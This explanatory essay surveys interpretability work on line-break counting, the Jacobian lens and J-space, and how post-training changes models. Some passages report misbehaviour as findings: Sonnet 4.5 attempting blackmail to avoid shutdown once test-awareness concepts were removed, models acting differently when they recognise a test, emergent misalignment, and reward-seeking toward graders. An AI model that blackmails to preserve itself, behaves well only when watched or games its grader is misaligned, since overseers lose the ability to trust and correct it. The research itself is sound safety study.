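In a simplified example, character counts and line widths are points on a circle, spaced 2 degrees per character, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. Suppose a head rotates the count by 16 degrees before comparing it with the width. A count of 42 then lines up with the width of 50, and the match score, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is 1. A count of 20 would be 44 degrees away and score 0.72. The same rotation matches 92 with 100, so the head can detect that about 8 characters remain whatever the width. A straight-line representation would not allow this, because the product of count and width keeps growing as the count increases.

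The real heads do something similar in more dimensions. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key weights, the similarity is almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the line is nearly full.

The output of one boundary head is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so one head is not enough to distinguish these distances. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates all the distances near the end of a line. When Gurnee and colleagues altered this estimate of the characters remaining as well, the newline prediction changed as expected.

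#### Deciding whether the next word fits

The model then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. In the graph for the main example, a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a feature that is active near the line boundary together activate a feature that predicts a line break. That feature makes the newline more probable and "aluminum" less probable. The model therefore computes a likely next word before it predicts whether the line will break.

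Near the end of the network, the model represents the remaining space on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. If the two are plotted against each other, the cases where the word fits lie on one side of a diagonal line, so a single weighted sum can determine whether to break the line. When the researchers applied such a boundary to real text, it scored an actual line break higher than another token 91% of the time.

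#### An illusion for the counter

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, also attend to "@@" in listings of code changes, where it marks a place that a line count might sensibly restart. If their explanation was right, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disrupt the count.

The model no longer predicted the line break correctly when "@@" was inserted into the main example, even though the line length was unchanged. The researchers also tested 180 character pairs. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction mostly resembled code or delimiters, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. This test supports the proposed mechanism more strongly than removing a component would, because it links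 a specific mistake to a specific part of the mechanism.

The researchers first used only probes and interventions, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent separately. The attribution graph led them to the right ones. They had to work out the simpler geometric description without the graph, and could do so only because they could measure characters and line widths exactly.

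The researchers do not know how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into a single line width, or how it handles words of more than one token. They also did not study how it decides whether to break the line when several next words of different lengths are plausible.

Other researchers have begun to study the same task in other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts newlines. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines at a fixed width. The counting curve emerged abruptly, just as the predictions became accurate. Removing the dimensions that would later hold the curve had no effect early in training, but did increasing damage as the curve took shape.

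## The J-space: concepts a model reasons with but does not write

Attribution graphs can show unwritten steps in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin", but they are laborious to produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced a less laborious way to look for such steps, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to output, either immediately or later in the text. Some of these words name concepts that the model uses to reach its answer but never writes down.

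### Turning an activation into words

The vector in the last layer is easy to read because the network converts it into a score for each token. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector in an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. It works well near the end of the network. In earlier layers it often returns meaningless word fragments, possibly because those layers use different directions for the same concept.

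The J-lens allows for what the intervening layers usually do. If a researcher changes the residual stream slightly at one layer and position, the final vector changes too, both at that position and, through attention, at later ones. A table called a Jacobian records how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, and over the current position and all later ones:

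J = average over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t of (change in final vector at t′) / (small change in vector at t)

Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result and convert it into word scores as the network would:

scores = output table × rescaled(J × h)

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

Averaging across texts removes effects that are specific to one text. Suppose a small nudge in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.02 in each of two texts. The same nudge raises the score of "red" by 0.05 in the first text and lowers it by 0.05 in the second. The average effect is 0.02 for "spider" and zero for "red", so the lens links that direction only with "spider".

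Later positions matter because a model often retrieves information before it is needed in the output. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda points out that when the J-lens ignores later positions, it performs only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's overall tests.

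An older method, the tuned lens, also corrects for differences between layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained a map for each layer to predict the model's final output. The tuned lens predicts that output so well that it tends to miss the intermediate steps. On a question that required identifying Mars and then giving its colour, it listed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three methods at predicting the next token. But on two-step questions, removing its directions disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing those of the other two.

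Each token has a J-lens vector at every layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough of these vectors could match almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually up to 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such sum. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

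### Changing a step in the reasoning

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers the J-lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", for example, would end up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with nothing else changed. After the swap, the model answered 6.

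They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing a replacement at random from the same category each time. The swap made the expected new answer the most probable in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer. If the first swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector already contains some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

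Other examples involve planning and arithmetic:

- **A rhyme:** After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens listed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme had changed as well, as in the "rabbit" experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku.
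- **A calculation:** Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. The J-lens ranked 21 first, then 42 a few layers later, and finally the answer, 49. Interventions that did not rely on the J-lens found that the same layers mattered for each step.
- **A choice:** The researchers showed a model its past choices between A and B, the latest of which was A, and told it that the outcome had made it either happy or sad. Before it answered, the J-lens listed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Exchanging these reversed the model's choice in both cases.

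Nanda found the last example particularly convincing. The relevant words appeared at the full stop that ended the prompt, where a system that only predicted the next token would not obviously need to represent "repeat" or "switch".

### The rest of the activation

These swaps show that J-lens vectors can redirect a model's reasoning. However, the model might also represent "spider" in other directions that work just as well, so Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens. For China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through various clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which typically explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

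| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| Individual J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The remainder contains most of the variance but produces less than half the effect. Even that effect nearly disappears when later layers cannot write the new concept into the J-space, so it too depends mainly on the J-space.

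This result is the best evidence that the J-space has a distinctive role in reasoning. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, point out in their commentary that part of the J-space's influence comes from how it is found, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. But a direction that makes the model more likely to say "spider" need not change the model's answer about the number of legs, so the selection method does not fully explain the result.

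The same swap can change the answers to different questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may represent small numbers in some other way.

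### Automatic and flexible tasks

If the J-space held everything the model knew about a text, changing its contents should affect every task that depends on that knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with passages in Spanish. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a question about the passage:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
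| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after a French sentence is inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, nearly all the answers that named or reasoned about the language changed, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence does not prove that the model is using it.

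The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still get the language from the passage. It seems to have done so when continuing the text but not when naming the language. This supports the idea that the two tasks use different pathways, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network could continue the text correctly if the passage's activations had changed too.

Line length gave a different result. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, even though the model broke its lines at about the right place, presumably using a counting mechanism like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65. When the model had to give only the first letter of the number, the same swap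 changed "F" to "S". In that case the count entered the J-space because the question required it, even though the model never wrote a number.

The swap did not change where the model broke its lines. This is less informative than the Spanish result, because the J-space contained almost no information about the count to swap.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that bypass the J-space "automatic". In "flexible" tasks, by contrast, the model has to pass a concept to whatever operation the prompt asks for. They suggest that one could even define an automatic task as one that does not need the J-space. This would make the central claim true by definition, and they acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. The distinction would be more useful with an independent measure of automaticity, such as how often the task occurs in the training text.

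Another experiment suggests that the J-space has more than one function. The model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up an iron tower, then had to name the country or, in another version, a different country. Removing "France" from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when that was the right answer, but it made the model wrongly say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing it from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both versions. The early representation therefore seems to help the model avoid giving an obvious answer.

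### Removing the strongest concepts

To see what a model can do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was likely to output next, so that the removal would affect its reasoning more than its output. Weaker concepts remained, so Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), exaggerates when it describes this as deleting the J-space entirely.

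Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent, and its predictions at most positions in ordinary text changed much less than on two-step questions. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. But when the removal covered the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance also dropped below the intact Haiku 4.5's on translation, summarising, analogies, writing sonnets and decoding shift ciphers.

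When the intervention did change a prediction in ordinary text, the model often produced a plausible but generic continuation that no longer reflected information implied by the context, such as the historical setting of a speech.

The results for mathematics problems fit this explanation. Removing J-space contents did much less harm when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Written steps give a model another place to store intermediate results.

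The results for factual recall are harder to explain. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that do not involve the J-space, yet scores on TriviaQA trivia questions also fell below those of Haiku 4.5. Recognising the right answer among several options may need less of the J-space than producing it unaided. Some trivia questions also require more than one step. A test that separated these two factors could help explain the lower scores.

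### Unwritten judgements

The J-lens can also list a model's apparent judgements about its situation. In one test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic and ignored them without saying why. While the model was reading them, the lens listed "fake", "fraud" and "injection". The word "injection" suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate a model. Nanda had not thought of this explanation when he first read the example, and he sees the lens as a good source of hypotheses about unexpected behaviour.

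Confirming such a hypothesis is harder. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never tried blackmail in 180 runs, and the J-lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed these and related words from the J-space, the model tried blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

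The researchers conclude that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour. Nanda expects the effect to be real but warns that its size is uncertain. The intervention may have stopped the model from *writing* that the scenario was a test, and the text a model has already written affects what it does next. Even if the J-lens showed no harmful plan, the model could still have one, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does.

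### A comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace. In neuroscience's global workspace theory, many specialised brain systems work separately, and a small selection of information becomes available to all of them at once. The comparison is about how a model uses information, and the researchers take no position on whether the model has conscious experiences.

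In their commentary, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcomed the findings but questioned two parts of the comparison. The first was ignition, the sudden change that they believe occurs when information enters the brain's workspace. The second was capacity, because about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, whereas people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Gurnee and colleagues added experiments on both points while Dehaene and Naccache were still writing the commentary.

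One experiment tested for ignition by replacing a country's initial vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the country. In early layers, activations followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. The switch became sharp somewhat earlier in the J-space, but it also appeared in the activation as a whole. The experiment therefore shows that the model settles on one interpretation, but not that entering the J-space causes this.

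To measure capacity, they gave the model lists of 80 words. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were present at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few, so the vectors were probably representing the category "animals" and not 80 separate items. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these results point to a limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble those in people.

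They also stress that loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer's activations pass through each layer only once per token. A transformer can partly make up for this by carrying out successive steps in successive layers and by using its earlier output as input.

Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The first, for which they think the evidence is strong, is that some representations are especially available for reasoning and report. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and where it goes. They are not yet convinced of this, because the representations might become available through many unrelated mechanisms that the J-lens happens to detect. The third is that this stream also connects specialised modules, as a global workspace does.

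Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that are best at copying J-space contents between positions. The most probable next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads, but the model's success at reporting a concept that the researchers had inserted into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. This suggests that many J-space contents share a route to later positions. Butlin and his co-authors reply that the researchers chose the heads by average scores, so each head may carry only some of the contents. A unified stream would also need a mechanism that brings concepts into the J-space, and no one yet knows what causes a concept to enter it.

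### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it cannot directly represent a concept whose name spans several tokens. For example, "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages that led up to each of about 12,700 common words, then averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear. With these averages they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the first tokens of the two names did not work. Like the tuned lens, this method sometimes shows the final answer too early.

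Even a perfect list of words would leave out how the concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to the thought that spiders have eight legs, or to a question about whether they do.

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readings are mostly unintelligible. The model may not yet have formed concepts that it could put into words, or the lens may fail to detect them. Later work suggests that the lens is at least partly responsible. *R-Lens* changes how the calculation passes backwards through the network so that errors spread less, which gives clearer readings in early layers and finds some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) address another problem, which is that some positions in the training prompts have very noisy effects that distort the average. Their J++ lens groups activations, calculates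 a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

### Tests on other models

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to replicate the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They calculated the lens from only 25 prompts, since the original paper had found that 10 worked almost as well as 1,000.

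| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts in prompts in several languages | replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Prompts with typing errors | replicated |
| Changing which item the model says it thought of | weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | moderate success |
| Two-step factual questions | swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
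| Rhymes and arithmetic | failed |

Nanda says that the core claims replicated. That seems generous, because the two-step questions, rhymes and arithmetic most directly test whether the model reasons with these concepts. He thinks the factual questions may have been too easy because they used pairs, such as France and Paris, that the model represents in similar ways. The other failures could come from mistakes in the replication or from the use of a less capable model. For now, the evidence that swapping an unwritten step redirects a model's reasoning comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

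Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the J-lens listed these when a sentence was ambiguous. When the researchers pushed activations away from the directions for these tokens, the model was less likely to recognise puns. For example, given the line that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, it missed the pun on "beat" and wrote about the nutritional benefits of eggs. However, simply removing these directions had little effect, so their role is uncertain.

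Results on small models are mixed. *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the method did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers compared, even with 150 training sequences instead of 30. *The Jacobian lens* found that the method did better in the middle layers of a model with 0.8 billion weights, but neither lens detected much on the poetry and word-association tests. Small models may do less reasoning of this kind within a single pass, or may represent the steps in a form that the lens cannot detect.

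Elie's *J-space, open models* tests whether changes in the middle layers affect the output for longer than changes elsewhere, as one might expect if the J-space holds concepts in mind. An AI agent ran the experiments on open models almost autonomously. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the effect of a change faded steadily with distance at every layer, and it faded more slowly in the early layers than in the middle ones. Elie is not a specialist and presents the work as exploratory. If the result holds up, the middle layers stand out for how the model can use their contents, not for how long those contents last.

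## A base model and its assistant compared: what refinement changes inside

Most of the J-space experiments used finished assistants, so they can't show which concepts came from pretraining and which came later. To find out, researchers compare a network with an earlier copy of itself. One of the clearest comparisons looks at GPT-2, a small model, before and after training with the narrow aim of making it write less abusive text.

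### Toxic words in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They trained a probe on a large collection of online comments, and it distinguished toxic comments from the rest with 94% accuracy. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space. The researchers then selected 128 neurons whose contributions to the residual stream point in a similar direction. One in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

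To test whether these vectors affect the model's output, they subtracted the layer-19 neuron's vector from the last layer while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit abusive text. This lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

They then trained the model with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair continued the same Wikipedia sentence. The preferred one was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 with its activations pushed in the probe's toxic direction. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score fell to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Before this training, GPT-2 continued "Holy" with a swear word, but the trained model wrote "cow, this is a great book!"

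The weights had hardly changed. Every set that Lee and colleagues compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the 128 neurons would still promote the same words if active. But they were less active on the same prompts, because the residual stream reaching them had shifted and matched their input weights less closely.

The shift came from many tiny changes in earlier layers, mostly to neurons that were inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 outputs a small negative number rather than zero. Suppose it outputs −0.1, and training moves its vector by 0.001 in the direction opposite to the useful shift. The two minus signs cancel, so the neuron adds 0.0001 in the useful direction. One such contribution is negligible, but 50,000 of them add up to 5. This explains why most of the vectors had moved opposite to the useful shift, a result that surprised the researchers.

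The study is good evidence that preference training can change what a model writes while leaving the mechanisms for the old behaviour in place. It is weaker evidence that less active toxic neurons explain the whole improvement. The shift stays in the residual stream until the last layer, so it could also lower the scores of toxic words directly. One could measure the neurons' share by reducing their activity by the same amount in the original model and checking how much of the improvement this reproduces. The researchers also used the same probe to create the rejected responses and to select the neurons, which made an effect on those neurons more likely. People's preferences would cover much more than the probe's single direction.

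Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were small and widespread because DPO penalises departures from the reference model. An earlier study, which fine-tuned without such a penalty, found that the changes acted like a wrapper in the late layers. The two studies also differed in other ways, so a better test would be to train copies of one model with different penalties.

### The shape of the change

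Reinforcement learning for reasoning also seems to change the weights in a simple way. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* analysed the difference between each table of weights before and after training. Any such difference can be written as a sum of simpler tables, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a table with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, the full difference contains about 26 million numbers, while one column and one row together contain 10,240.

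*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the largest of these simple parts recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This held for eight models and seven training algorithms, and a later version extended the tests to 13 models and ten algorithms. The part also grew almost linearly during training. By extrapolating from early training, the researchers could finish up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

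Training may still have changed many weights, since one column multiplied by one row can alter every entry in the table. A simple change to the weights can also change behaviour in complicated ways, because the same small adjustment acts on every token the model reads and its effect depends on everything the base model already computes. We have to look at activations to find out what the adjustment does.

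### Reading the user's message as the Assistant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the J-lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to its base model. In one prompt, a user mentions having taken some Tylenol and says that all the pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, which is a dangerous overdose. These were among the strongest words at "is", before the user had asked for anything:

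| Dose | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| 8,000 mg | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" | "pain", "now", "feels" |

The two models gave similar answers, so post-training had not taught the post-trained model that 8,000 mg is dangerous. But the assessment appeared earlier in that model than in the base model. The timing differed in the same way on nine prompts in which the user mentioned a bereavement while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" were prominent in both models while they were answering, but they were more prominent in the post-trained model while it was still reading the prompt.

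Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model can use the user's tokens in this way because it no longer has to predict what the user will write next. It may learn to do so through the "precaching" that Rofin and colleagues found in small networks. Corrections from the Assistant's response would then pass back to the model's processing of the user's message during training.

The base model may also represent the danger at "is", but in a form that the J-lens doesn't detect. The lens finds what a model is disposed to output, and a base model reading a user's sentence is disposed to continue writing as the user. A probe for dangerous doses, trained separately on each model's activations, could show whether the base model recognizes the danger only later or already represents it at "is".

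### Roleplay, preferences and forbidden thoughts

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs that the post-trained model keeps track of its own behaviour. They had it play 40 characters, from a demon to a parent, and gave it 12 long conversations in which the Assistant gradually stopped behaving like Claude. At the token that opens the Assistant's turn, the J-lens often listed "disclaimer" or "fictional". Neither word ranked highly when the model was responding as Claude, or when the base model was given the same conversations. "Disclaimer" did not appear in any of the transcripts, so the lens was not just repeating the text.

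In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then started its response with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space immediately after that option. It was much weaker in the base model, and also when the researchers supplied the preferred option, a factual error or a choice that made no sense for a fictional person.

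The model still wrote an argument for the unwanted option in 88% of cases. In 11% it ended its turn, and in the one remaining case it backtracked only to write that it had no preferences. When the supplied answer was a factual error or the fictional person's senseless choice, the model wrote an argument for it only 3% of the time. So "BUT" marks a conflict with the model's earlier choices that has little visible effect on what it writes. The researchers don't report an experiment in which they removed "BUT", so we don't know whether it has an effect elsewhere.

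The hardest result to interpret comes from asking both models to copy a sentence while not thinking about one of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both models copied every sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept still appeared in the J-space in nearly every trial. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. None of these words appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

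Gurnee and colleagues call it speculative to say that the model noticed its failure, because the words might be a response to the instruction instead. Suppression almost always failed here, so there were hardly any successes to compare. Their other prompts, on which suppression sometimes worked, would allow a better test. If the words are a response to the failure, they should be rarer when the concept stays out of the J-space.

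### Training the answer to a question nobody asks

If post-training changes a model's thoughts by changing what it is disposed to say, developers should be able to do this deliberately. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They took 10,000 tasks, stopped the model partway through each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They then trained the model only on the answers, each a few paragraphs applying principles from Anthropic's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave.

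After this training, the model behaved better on tasks where nobody interrupted it, although the training had included no examples of the better behaviour. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in its J-space during those tasks, and removing them reversed most of the improvement. This is stronger evidence than the "BUT" and "damn" results because it connects a change in training to a change in activations, and uses an intervention to connect that change to behaviour. It also raises the question of why training a model to talk about honesty should make it act more honestly.

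### A character learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can write as, and that people who use Claude are mostly dealing with this character. The base model learns to write as many characters during pretraining because, to predict a story, an interview or a forum argument, it has to represent the people in it, including what they know and want. The paper names this idea and collects the evidence for it, but does not claim to have originated it.

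The theory predicts that training on a response to a prompt makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. This would explain *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code for simple programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Training on old-fashioned names for birds had a similarly broad effect. For example, the model said that the United States had 38 states, the number it had in the late nineteenth century.

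Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability that the Assistant is careful and 10% that it is malicious. If a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as a careful one to slip a security hole into a customer's code, one example of this raises the probability of malice to 69%. If the customer asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters might be equally likely to write it, and the probability stays at 10%. Consistent with this, when researchers trained on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, the broad misalignment did not appear.

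This is difficult to explain if training only strengthens particular outputs, because the outputs were the same. The reasoning resembles the view of preference training as Bayesian updating, except that the updating is over characters rather than individual responses.

Several findings from inside networks support the theory:

- **Features carry over.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. One trained on a base model usually works well on the post-trained version, so most features seem to keep their meaning.
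- **Misalignment uses an old feature.** In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that had become more active. Strengthening or weakening it increased or reduced the bad behaviour. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters.
- **The Assistant has neighbours.** In several models, one direction in activation space separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters, and helpful human professionals lie close to the Assistant's end. The direction already exists in the base models.

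The second finding is the most persuasive because it includes an intervention. The first could partly reflect the method. Marks and colleagues point out that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers would overestimate the share of features that are inherited.

Another test is to change the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems made the later assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Stories about AI may also explain why Claude Opus 4 gave its goal as making paperclips when the researchers began its response with a reference to its "secret goal". Making paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how post-training would have rewarded that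 answer.

### Behaviour that doesn't look like a character's

Models also give answers that no ordinary character would give. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, answered "No", then apologised and corrected itself. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limits. An author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a scientist who gets it wrong, but the scientist is still a character. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour and strange behaviour can be explained as a badly written character. The theory is easier to test when it predicts in advance how a particular piece of training will generalise, as with the requests for insecure code.

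A more serious difficulty comes from text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promised to ask an easy question about dice if a coin landed heads, or for help with a mass poisoning if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model complete it. Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variations, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

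A coin flip does not depend on which task Claude prefers, so a post-trained model whose predictions of the flip favor that task is no longer simply predicting what a user would write. Post-trained models also contain some features that their base models lack. These made up under 1% of all features in one comparison, and they often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Even a small proportion could matter a great deal, since refusing is one of the main behaviors that distinguish an assistant from its base model.

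### Masks, simulators and routers

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network might have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues compare several views of this possibility.

The most alarming view is the "shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction and usually drawn with a friendly mask. In this view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and might stop. The view at the other extreme treats the network as something like an operating system or a physics engine, running a simulation that contains the Assistant. Any goals belong to the Assistant and not to the network, just as a person's goals don't belong to the laws of physics.

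An intermediate case is the router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the results, so in that case the user is misled although no character has lied. One could look for the difference in the activations, which should contain some representation of the results if Alice is lying but not if Bob is speaking.

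The coin toss does not settle which picture is right, because the network might have preferences of its own, the Assistant's traits might leak into other text, or the network might have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way. There is some evidence against the strongest version of the shoggoth picture, in which the network is an agent with steady aims of its own. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued as if the words came from a file of computer code, much as a base model might. An agent with steady aims would presumably show them there too, though a patient one might not.

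Marks and colleagues expect persona selection to explain a good deal because reusing characters is an easy way for training to succeed. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human games. They say assistants might come to depend less on characters from pretraining if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning, though they had not seen this happen during 2025.

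### Behaving well for the grader

Results published five months later make that possibility more pressing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader (whatever scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that does what training rewarded without representing a grader is not reward-seeking in this sense.

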